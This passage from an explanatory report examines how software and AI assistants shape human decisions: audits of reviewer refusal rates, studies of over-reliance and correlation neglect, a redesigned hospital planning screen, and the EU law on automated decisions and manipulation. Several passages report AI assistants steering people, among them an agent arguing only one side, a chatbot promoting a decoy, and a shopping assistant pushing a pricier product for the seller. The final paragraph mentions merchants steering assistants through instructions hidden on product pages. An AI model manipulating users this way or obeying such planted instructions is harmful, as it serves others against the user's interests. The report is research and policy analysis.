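| Refusals | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong recommendations refused | 9 | 9 |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 9% |

Both units refuse 1.2% of recommendations. Unit A has accurate software and attentive reviewers, while Unit B lets 91 errors through. An auditor therefore can't interpret a low refusal rate without knowing how often the software is wrong. If an independent check puts the error rate at 10%, a unit that refuses 1.2% of recommendations can't have caught more than 12% of the errors. A high refusal rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careful either, since a reviewer who refuses a random tenth of recommendations catches only about a tenth of the errors.

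An auditor can distinguish the two units directly with seeded errors, by slipping in files with a known fault, such as a phone that has changed hands, and counting how many the reviewers refuse. These files must look real but be unable to lead to a strike. The auditor should also include some files without faults, to check whether the reviewers are refusing indiscriminately.

The test needs a fair number of files, because a unit that catches all 20 seeded errors could still be missing up to about 14% of such errors, at 95% confidence. A unit that catches all 60 could be missing up to about 5%. The auditor can also return an approved file with a different target in it and see whether the officer objects.

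The auditor can look for the consequences of refusing a recommendation in personnel files and in the procedure itself. The files can show whether the officers who refused most often were reprimanded or denied promotion. The procedure shows whether a refusal requires a written justification and a call to a superior while an approval takes one click. The auditor should also ask whether anyone has ever had to answer for approving a recommendation that turned out to be wrong. If refusals have damaged careers and bad approvals have not, reviewers have an incentive to approve doubtful cases, however much time they have to check them.

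## Presenting options so that the person can judge

A reviewer who has enough time, and nothing to fear from refusing, can still judge only what the software shows her. The screen's designer must decide which options to show and in what order, whether and when to recommend one, which arguments to give, how long to make her wait and what to teach her beforehand. Even designs meant to protect her judgement are choice architecture, and most of them make decisions slower or less accurate.

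### Disclosing the filter and choosing an order

A specific disclosure gives the hospital's manager something to check. The planning software could display: "This list leaves out plans above £2 million. One of them transfers 12 patients and costs £2.1 million." She could open that plan with a click and read it in two minutes. General warnings about bias, by contrast, have done little to weaken steering.

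The evidence for this design is indirect. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defences against manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem alone. This suggests that naming one hidden plan should help more than linking to 37 of them. But naming one plan also favours it over the other hidden plans, so the designer needs a defensible rule for choosing it, such as picking the hidden plan that does best on the manager's own figures.

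Random order stops a vendor from profiting from first place, but it doesn't stop a manager from taking whatever comes first, and it discards any useful ranking. Suppose managers choose purely by position, in the proportions used earlier (70%, 20% and 10%). By the hospital manager's own scores for plans A, B and C, the average choice costs £2.905 million if the best plan comes first and £2.983 million if the order is random, a difference of about £78,000 per decision. Random order makes sense when the options are nearly tied or nobody can defend a ranking. If the person has stated a criterion, the software should rank by that.

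### Recommending where people need help

In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) tested which recommendations help people most in a simulated hiring task. Each of 1,083 participants decided whether to hire 25 applicants, with a $2 bonus if a randomly picked decision was correct. Participants knew the role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only a personality type from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, compared with 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. Someone who reasoned perfectly from either the role or the personality type would have been right 76% of the time.

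| Algorithm | What it recommended | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Its best guess for every applicant | 76.2% |
| Triage | The same, but nothing for types B and C | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | Advice fitted to sales and communications, but nothing for types B and C | 80.1% |
| Complementary | Advice fitted to sales and communications, for every applicant | 81.6% |

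The predictive algorithm recommended hiring type E because at least half of all type-E applicants were good. That count included engineers, whom participants could recognise as good without help. Fewer than half of the other type-E applicants were good, so the complementary algorithm advised against hiring type E, and participants often overruled it when the applicant was an engineer. If participants had always followed it, the complementary algorithm could not have done better than the predictive one, but it gave better advice where people were unsure.

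Both algorithms that sometimes withheld advice beat the predictive one, which supports withholding advice where people are likely to be right. However, the most accurate group got advice on every applicant. A Stanford article in Forbes India calls that group's recommendations selective, but only their design targeted particular cases. The difference between the two complementary versions could be due to chance. In theory, the version that sometimes withheld advice should have won, since a perfectly rational participant would have made only one mistake with it. Its complexity may have confused people. Of the 961 participants who had an algorithm, 376 incorrectly answered at least one question about how it worked.

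To use this approach, a designer has to learn where people go wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess propose looking at what an organisation would gain by reversing people's unaided decisions in each kind of case. Suppose recruiters reject 40 of 100 similar applicants, and 25 of those 40 would have been good hires and 15 bad. If a good hire is worth +1 and a bad one −1, hiring all 40 would gain 10, so the software should recommend hiring. If only 15 would have been good, hiring all 40 would lose 10, so the software should make no recommendation, provided that most of the 60 people the recruiters hired were good. The gain is hard to estimate because employers seldom learn how rejected applicants would have performed.

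Software can also make this choice separately for each person. According to Harvard's engineering school, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos built a system that learned when to show a recommendation, a partial explanation or nothing, based on the person's skill, their enjoyment of analytical thinking and the AI's confidence. In experiments with 316 and 964 people, who chose exercise for fictitious patients, participants made more accurate decisions with the version trained for accuracy than when they always received a recommendation with an explanation. The system comes close to Mills's definition of a hypernudge because it adjusts its presentation in response to the person. A vendor could train a similar system to maximise sales, and the user would see no difference on the screen.

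### When agreement adds no evidence

An assistant can mislead someone by agreeing with her, even if nobody intends to steer her. On 30 November 2026 (the date given by Sky News Arabia), MIT announced a framework that concerns *correlation neglect*, the habit of treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence.

For example, suppose the hospital manager starts with even odds that a plan will work. A nurse's report makes success twice as likely as failure, but the bed figures, taken separately, make failure three times as likely as success. The combined odds are 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, a 40% chance of success, so she should reject the plan. An assistant then supports the plan, but it has read only the nurse's report, so its support gives her no new evidence. If she counts it as new evidence anyway, the odds become 2/3 × 2 = 4/3, a 57% chance of success, and she approves the plan.

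In the paper behind the announcement, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, measure evidence by the logarithm of such odds. Let *h* be the person's evidence, *a* the AI's, and *β* her trust in the AI, with 1 meaning that she doesn't discount it. If she ignores the overlap, she decides by the sign of

h + βa

Let *λ* be the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. The model predicts that a sufficiently weak AI will make her less accurate than she would be alone if

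λ > 1 − β/2

With full trust (*β* = 1), this happens once she has more than half of the AI's evidence. With half trust, the threshold rises to three-quarters. Some distrust therefore protects a person who double-counts, but it also reduces what she gains from a strong AI. Kong and colleagues conclude that a designer should withhold the advice of an AI that is too weak, provide it when the AI adds enough, and let a strong enough AI decide alone.

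The predicted harm is modest. By the model's formula, someone with full trust who is right 76% of the time when deciding alone would, in the worst case, be right just under 75% of the time.

Kong and colleagues also applied the model to existing data from online workers who answered questions in physics, mathematics and moral reasoning, saw an AI's response and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, but the workers' main problem was trusting the AI too little, giving it only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The AI's evidence overlapped little with theirs, by about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for a smaller Llama model, and the data ruled out the possibility that the workers ignored this overlap completely.

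Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) reports that adjusting trust improved joint performance by 2.6 percentage points. The gain came from a simulation, not from people using a new interface. Kong and colleagues replaced the workers' final choices with a rule that followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements instead of 70%, which raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, probably because only the workers could judge the AI's reasoning.

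Better evidence of double-counting comes from a study of professionals. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists treated AI predictions as independent of their own information and also gave them too little weight. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance.

According to Infobae, the MIT framework could lead to interfaces that warn users when the assistant's reasoning overlaps with theirs. A simpler design would list what the manager told the assistant separately from what the assistant added, so that she could see when it had added nothing. Both ideas still need testing with users.

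### Recording the person's view first

One reason to record the person's judgement before the conversation starts is that an assistant can't echo a view it hasn't heard. Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues (2023), in *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging*, describe three timings for a machine's advice. Immediate advice is quick but tends to anchor people. Advice after a first decision makes them compare two answers, and advice on request also makes them consider how sure they are. Ganapini and colleagues would reserve immediate advice for cases where the machine is confident and has a better record than people do.

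Early research on this kind of forced reflection, known as *cognitive forcing*, was promising. According to *AI Watchdog*, it reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did in one-off decisions. But in an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, three versions failed, particularly among participants who disliked effortful thinking.

A newer experiment suggests that it matters which question people are asked. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort. Asking how the result would change if one step were different worked less well, and combining the two questions brought no benefit. But participants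 found the "what if" question more helpful, so a designer who relied on user ratings would have chosen the less effective question.

Recording a view first offers limited protection against an assistant that argues. In the Anthropic trial, most of the analysts who had already taken a side switched when the agent favoured the other one. Recording a view may also lead people to give good advice too little weight. The workers in Kong's data all answered before seeing the AI's response and underweighted it, but without a comparison group, it is unclear whether answering first caused this.

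### Arguing for two options, or only asking questions

When an agent argues for only one option, as the one in the Anthropic trial did, the natural remedy is to have it give the strongest case for at least two, at the same length and with the same kinds of facts. People may be willing to hear a case against their own inclination. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 participants compared three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas. The most common choice, at 40%, was the adviser that reasoned from the participant's own values but recommended the option those values seemed to oppose. The study measured which adviser people preferred to ask, so it doesn't show that they would decide better with that adviser's help.

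Two cases take longer to read than one, and they can create a false balance. The fund investors would have been worse off with an eloquent case for the dominated fund. The software should therefore check for dominated options first and, if it finds one, label it as dominated instead of presenting a case for it.

Another approach is to ask questions and leave the answer to the person. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested this in August 2025. BIT, the Behavioural Insights Team, gave 3,793 British and American adults problems designed to trigger known biases. Some worked alone, some had to consult a chatbot that gave normal answers, and some had to consult one with instructions to ask reflective questions instead. (A fourth group could choose whether to open the chatbot.) The table shows how far an irrelevant feature of each problem shifted people's choices, in percentage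 points:

| Irrelevant feature | No chatbot | Chatbot answers | Chatbot asks questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money already spent on a worse venue | 29 | 16 | 24 |
| Bad luck on the better taxi route | 32 | 10 | 25 |
| A decoy magazine subscription | 10 | 30 | 17 |

Direct answers reduced the first two biases but tripled the effect of the decoy. In BIT's own trials, the chatbot could identify the decoy, explain that it pushes people toward the option it resembles, and then recommend that option as the most logical choice. Results with the reflective version did not differ significantly from those with no chatbot (at the 5% level) on any of these problems, though it did make people's answers to two similar moral dilemmas more consistent. People took almost ten minutes with either version, compared with six working alone.

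94% of people finished without a chatbot, compared with 70% with the answering version and 65% with the reflective one. BIT calculates that, in the worst case, these dropouts could substantially shrink or even reverse some of the effects.

### Delay and training

Adding a delay is easy, but waiting for an answer can make it seem better. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists an extra click among the ways to slow people down at critical moments. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) made 240 people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for a chatbot to start responding. Those who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the answers as more thoughtful and useful than those who waited 2 seconds did, and many took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating. The length of the wait did not change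 how people used the chatbot.

A delay should therefore give the person something to do, such as writing down a view or opening a rejected plan. Delays should also be rare, because thirty seconds on each of 200 routine approvals a day adds up to 100 minutes.

*Boosting* means teaching people a skill that helps them choose well, instead of changing the presentation. It could help with software that the hospital doesn't control, but there is little evidence that people can learn to resist steering. After its main test, BIT gave everyone new decoy and sunk-cost problems to answer without a chatbot. Those who had used one earlier were no less biased than the rest. However, the chatbot was not a training course, and in the month-long study of AI and news, people who had received guiding questions showed better unaided judgement.

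Explanations may work better when people also get feedback on their decisions. *Max-Planck-Institut*, an article on the German site wissen.de, describes how Julian Berger, Stefan Herzog and colleagues reanalysed 74 studies. People working with AI tended to outperform either people or AI alone when they received explanations and learned whether each decision was right. Results were clearly worse when people received explanations without feedback. Only ten of the studies gave any feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern.

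Training should probably teach a specific check instead of general suspicion. To see which fund was cheaper, the fund investors needed to know how to turn two fees into one percentage, and knowing that chatbots can be biased would not have helped them do that.

### When protecting judgement lowers accuracy

Less directive support can make people less accurate, because advice is often good. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) reports that human–AI combinations often made worse decisions than the better of the two did alone. In Kong's data, GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, compared with 85.1% when the workers had the final say, so a designer who cared only about accuracy on such questions would leave the decision to the model.

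The fund experiment helps to show when protection is worth its cost. If the neutral chatbot promotes the better fund in a share *q* of cases and the worse one in the rest, the results for good and bad advice imply that the percentage of investors choosing well is

87.2q + 34.4(1 − q)

which exceeds the 63.7% who chose well without advice when *q* is above about 0.55. Now suppose a blanket delay made people ignore half of all advice, good or bad. It would improve their choices only if the chatbot promoted the worse fund in more than about 45% of cases. Otherwise, the good advice they ignored would cost them more than the bad advice.

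A better design reduces the influence of bad advice more than that of good advice. To do this, it must give people an easy way to tell the two apart, such as showing the manager's own figure for each transfer or naming the plan that the filter removed.

When values differ, accuracy also has a narrower meaning, which is how well a choice fits the values of the person making it. There is no objectively correct amount for a hospital to pay to avoid moving a patient. If the software counts each transfer as a £5,000 cost and the manager counts it as £30,000, a screen that makes her follow the software's ranking more reliably makes her choices less accurate by her own standard.

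Protective designs also reflect somebody's aims. Someone has to decide which two plans get a full argument and when the manager is likely to be right without help. The hospital should therefore set these rules itself, show them to its managers and test their effects as it would test the vendor's ranking.

### A redesigned screen

The hospital's original screen showed plans A, B and C, with A already ticked, and confirmed A twenty minutes later. The redesign keeps three options but selects them differently. Before any plan appears, the manager enters what she would pay to avoid one transfer, in a box with no suggested figure. She enters £30,000. The software removes the vendor's bonus and the old price limit, and scores all 40 plans with her figure.

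The three best plans might all rely on temporary wards, which would leave her with little real choice. The software therefore shows the best plan overall, the best one without temporary wards and the cheapest. Suppose these are E, D and B:

| Plan | Price | Patients transferred | Manager's score | Why it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | £2.1 million | 12 | £2.46 million | Best by her figure |
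| D | £1.9 million | 30 | £2.80 million | Best without temporary wards |
| B | £1.2 million | 60 | £3.00 million | Cheapest |

The screen then shows equally long arguments for E and B, along with the figure that the choice between them depends on. Plan E costs £900,000 more than B and spares 48 patients a transfer, which is £18,750 per transfer avoided. She should prefer E if avoiding a transfer is worth more than that to her, and B if it is worth less. On cost and transfers alone, either E or B beats Plan D whatever value she puts on a transfer, but D is the fallback if she doubts that the temporary wards will be ready.

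She makes a provisional choice, and only then sees the software's recommendation and the weights behind it. She can open the other 37 plans at any point. Nothing happens automatically if she doesn't respond, and the software doesn't prompt her again after a refusal.

Reading three plans took six minutes on the old screen. The new one adds perhaps three minutes to settle on a figure, four to read the two cases and two to compare her choice with the recommendation, for a total of 15 minutes. That would nearly fill her old 20-minute window, so the software should show the plans at 9 a.m., when they are ready. The nine extra minutes are easy to justify for a decision about emptying a block of wards, but for 50 linen orders a week they would add up to seven and a half hours.

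To find out whether the redesign works, the hospital group could run its randomised audit with both screens, using closed cases in which one plan is clearly better by the figure the manager gave beforehand. Managers using the old screen would give their figure on a separate form. The software would recommend the better plan in half of the cases and a worse one in the rest. The results might look like this:

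| | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the better plan when the software recommended it | 90% | 85% |
| Chose the better plan when the software recommended a worse one | 40% | 70% |
| Flip effect | 50 points | 15 points |
| Typical time | 6 minutes | 15 minutes |

The fall in the flip effect shows success only if the managers also choose well, because a screen so confusing that people chose at random would have a flip effect of zero. In this invented result, the new screen gains 30 points when the recommendation is bad and loses 5 when it is good. It therefore improves decisions overall unless the software recommends the better plan in more than about 86% of cases (30/35). The group can estimate that share by scoring the software's past recommendations with its managers' own figures.

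## What the law counts as a human decision

European Union law has no general test for whether someone who decides with the help of software has really decided. Instead, several narrower rules protect different people. Data protection law protects the person a decision is about, such as a loan applicant. Consumer law and the rules for online platforms protect the person who chooses, provided she is a consumer or a user of the platform. The AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, includes some protections for both groups.

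### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the decision.

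In guidelines known as WP251, the Union's data protection authorities say that an organisation cannot get around the word "solely" just by having an employee click "approve". Burns Media's *GDPR Article 22 automated decision making* likewise notes that a rubber stamp does not take a decision outside Article 22. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* advises companies to check that the reviewer has enough information, authority and ability to depart from the software's recommendation. Nobody has set a minimum time per case or a minimum rate of refusal, so an organisation would have to prove real review with the kind of evidence described for military targeting, such as review times and deliberately planted errors.

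### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on credit scores. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as those others did.

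OQ asked to see her data and to have some entries deleted as incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The vendor in the hospital example likewise says that the choice was the manager's. The data protection commissioner in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

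The CJEU went through three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The CJEU read this word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
3. It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that a score that was too low led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

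The score therefore played a "determining role", and calculating it counted as a decision by SCHUFA. The CJEU also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculates scores.

This reasoning treats the decision as the agency's rather than the bank's. It doesn't establish that the bank's employees decided nothing, and the CJEU left open whether the bank's own refusal also fell under Article 22. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* describes the banks as following the scores in almost all credit decisions, but the Wiesbaden finding covered only low scores. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants have low scores. A bank refuses 190 of them and also refuses 200 of the other 800 for its own reasons. The bank has followed the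 score in 790 cases, or 79%, but in 95% of the low-score cases. An applicant with a low score could have a strong complaint against the agency even if the bank's staff use their own judgment for everyone else.

### What the judgment leaves unclear

The CJEU did not say how "strongly" a lender must draw on a score for the score to count as a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling relied on a factual finding about how lenders used this score, so another agency's score might not count. The finding is also only a follow rate, and a careful loan officer might have refused the same people after reading their payslips. The legal test is therefore easier to meet than a test of the flip effect, but it could attribute some independent human judgements to the machine.

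It is also uncertain how far the ruling covers a bank that calculates its own scores. The score could still play a determining role, but the CJEU's practical argument would be weaker, because the bank would know how it calculated the score and could explain it.

The CJEU left open whether SCHUFA's scoring was unlawful. As Michalsons explains, it sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to determine whether a German statute authorised the practice. The Wiesbaden court had doubted this because the statute regulated the use of scores, not their creation.

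### Later cases

In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority applied the judgment to KSV1870, a credit agency. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, an energy supplier had confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it within about a minute. The authority reconstructed the process and found no human involvement. KSV1870 had no contract with the customer, no statutory permission and no consent, so none of the exceptions covered its score. The supplier could rely on the contract exception for its own automatic screening, but the authority reprimanded it for not explaining the process. The same month, the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 for sending boilerplate replies to people whose credit card applications its software had rejected.

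In the largest case, the Dutch authority, working with its French counterpart, CNIL, fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for automated decisions about drivers (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low (Mills & Reeve, *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making*, 2026). The authority found that no human had assessed these cases. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*), and it has appealed.

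The authorities in all three countries found no human involvement, so these cases don't show how much would have been enough. They leave open the harder case of an employee who looks at each file and nearly always agrees with the software.

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet* on the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision (A&O Shearman, *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*). The person is entitled to learn the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data, and the CJEU suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, goes further and argues that explainable AI is essential for meeting Article 22's transparency duties. Such an explanation could help an applicant find a wrong entry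 in her file, but it would not show whether anyone at the bank had considered her case.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those for recruitment and credit assessment. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse their output.

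That last requirement is modest, because a clerk can know about automation bias and still accept every score. In the experiment with a biased writing assistant, a warning did not reduce the shift in people's opinions. National Law Review argues that oversight under the Act must be substantive and not just a procedure, which would make the power to override matter more than the warning.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that the regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026. A second article in the National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment.

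### The ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the Act, which bans certain uses of AI outright, has applied since February 2025. The same amendment added bans on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator, dates these to 2 December 2026. They do not affect the older ban on manipulation, which requires all of the following:

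- An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
- She takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her, to another person or to a group.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it also requires distortion and significant harm.

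The words "another person" matter for professional work because they cover cases where software steers a doctor into harming a patient. Practice Fusion's pain alert, which had a hidden sponsor and affected opioid prescriptions, comes close to this. But the ban probably would not have applied to it, because people wrote its fixed rules and the Act does not generally count such software as AI.

### Deceptive interfaces

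Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) prohibits online platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort their ability to make free and informed decisions. It requires no proof of harm. Under the article, the European Commission may issue guidance on specific practices, including repeatedly asking users for a choice they have already made. An adaptive system may do this after a user refuses.

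But EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes two large gaps in the rule. It covers only online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, and it excludes practices that the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers. That directive, the core of EU consumer law since 2005, prohibits businesses from using misleading or aggressive practices toward consumers. Its general test is whether a practice is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision about a purchase that she would not otherwise have made. Most steering in a shop therefore falls under the directive and outside Article 25. Goodwin (2025) adds that the laws use different words for similar conduct, such as "deceive", "manipulate" and "materially distort", which has caused confusion about which law applies.

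On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the directive. Its Article 10 would extend a ban like the DSA's to every trader with an online interface. Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that it would also ban defaults that consumers have to reject, such as pre-ticked boxes. As of 4 December 2026, the proposal still had to go through the legislative process, and its rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

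### A clerk who follows the score

Consider two invented cases. In one, a bank clerk receives an outside agency's score with each loan application, spends about a minute on the file, and refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. In the other, a retailer's shopping assistant uses a woman's past purchases to persuade her to buy a washing machine that costs €80 more than one that would suit her equally well. The table shows how the rules apply in December 2026:

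| Rule | Status | Clerk | Shopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Covers the agency, and the bank if the review is a token one | Probably not, as the effect is too small |
| AI Act, Article 14 | From 2 December 2027 | Yes | No, not a high-risk use |
| AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Only with manipulation and significant harm | Probably not, for lack of significant harm |
| DSA, Article 25 | In force | No | Only on a platform, and seldom there |
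| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | No, she is not a consumer | Yes, if distortion is likely |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposal | No | Yes, if adopted |

The applicant's best case is against the agency. A 97% refusal rate is close to the finding in SCHUFA, and because the agency has no contract with her, it needs statutory authorisation or her explicit consent.

The applicant's case against the bank depends on the clerk's role. If the clerk reads the payslips, may approve a low score without a manager's permission and can explain why she approved three of the hundred, the bank can argue that a person decided. If she sees only the score, or has to justify every approval to a superior, the review looks token. The bank might then rely on the contract exception, which would oblige it to offer the applicant human intervention, but this would do little for the applicant if a second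 clerk also followed the score.

None of this protects the clerk's own judgement. Suppose the agency's software learns that she approves fewer loans when low scores appear in red, and starts showing them to her that way. Article 5 could apply if this were purposeful manipulation and led her to refuse someone a mortgage wrongly, but the applicant would be unlikely to know about the display and so to complain about it. The hospital manager has even less protection, because she is not a consumer. Article 22 is unlikely to help the patients either, since a choice between ward plans is not obviously a decision about any one patient.

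### A shopper steered by an assistant

If the manufacturer of the more expensive washing machine paid for the promotion and the assistant did not disclose the payment, a consumer authority would have a fairly simple case of hidden advertising. The case is harder if the retailer earns more on that machine and everything the assistant says about it is true.

The first difficulty would be proving *distortion*. Suppose a randomised test shows that 30% of shoppers buy the more expensive machine when the assistant is neutral and 60% buy it when the assistant promotes it. That is good evidence that the promotion changes decisions. But of every 60 shoppers who buy the promoted machine, 30 would have bought it anyway (assuming that the promotion put nobody off), so no single buyer can show that the promotion probably changed her own choice. An authority can avoid this problem by arguing about the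 average consumer, but it would still need data that only the retailer has. And if the assistant gives each shopper a different argument, there is no single presentation to test.

Intent matters under Article 5 because the techniques must be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive. The assistant may have learned by trial and error which arguments work on tired people, without anyone at the company asking for that or knowing about it. Under the Act, the distortion of behaviour can be an effect rather than an aim, but a company could still argue that the technique was not purposefully manipulative or deceptive.

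Harm is the condition most likely to defeat a complaint under Article 5. If 10,000 shoppers use the assistant, 3,000 of them each pay €80 more than they would have. Together they lose €240,000, but no single shopper loses much. The ban mentions harm to a group, but its wording does not settle whether many small losses count as significant harm.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would make proof easier, because its Article 34 would let courts and authorities order traders to disclose evidence of how an online practice works, subject to protection for trade secrets. It would also recognise that a consumer can be vulnerable because of her circumstances, not only her age or disability. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) count this among the important clarifications in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. But the circumstance must be grave enough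 to impair her judgement, and being tired after work would seldom qualify, even if a system waited for that moment.

The proposal's limits on personalisation are narrow too. It would prohibit advertising based on profiling only if the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or uses sensitive data such as health records. Traders could otherwise still use ordinary purchase histories. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the proposal leaves out a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which was part of the Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment. In May, the DSA Observatory (2026) had called for the law to treat exploiting "digital vulnerability" explicitly as a breach of the professional diligence that traders owe consumers.

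Stricter rules would apply to an assistant that can make purchases itself. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that the user would decide at the start whether to confirm every purchase, some or none. Whatever she chose, the assistant would have to disclose any conflict of interest, such as a payment to its provider for proposing a contract, and ask her to confirm. This rule would not cover an assistant that only recommends products, though such an assistant may be just as persuasive. Confirmation may also do little once the assistant has persuaded the user, since most of the chatbot's effect in the e-book experiment remained when the sponsored books carried labels.

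Merchants could also steer the assistant instead of the shopper, for example with instructions hidden on a product page. William Fry points out that Article 10 does not address this, because it covers interfaces that deceive consumers. Whether the general rules would apply depends on whether a decision by the shopper's software counts as her own.
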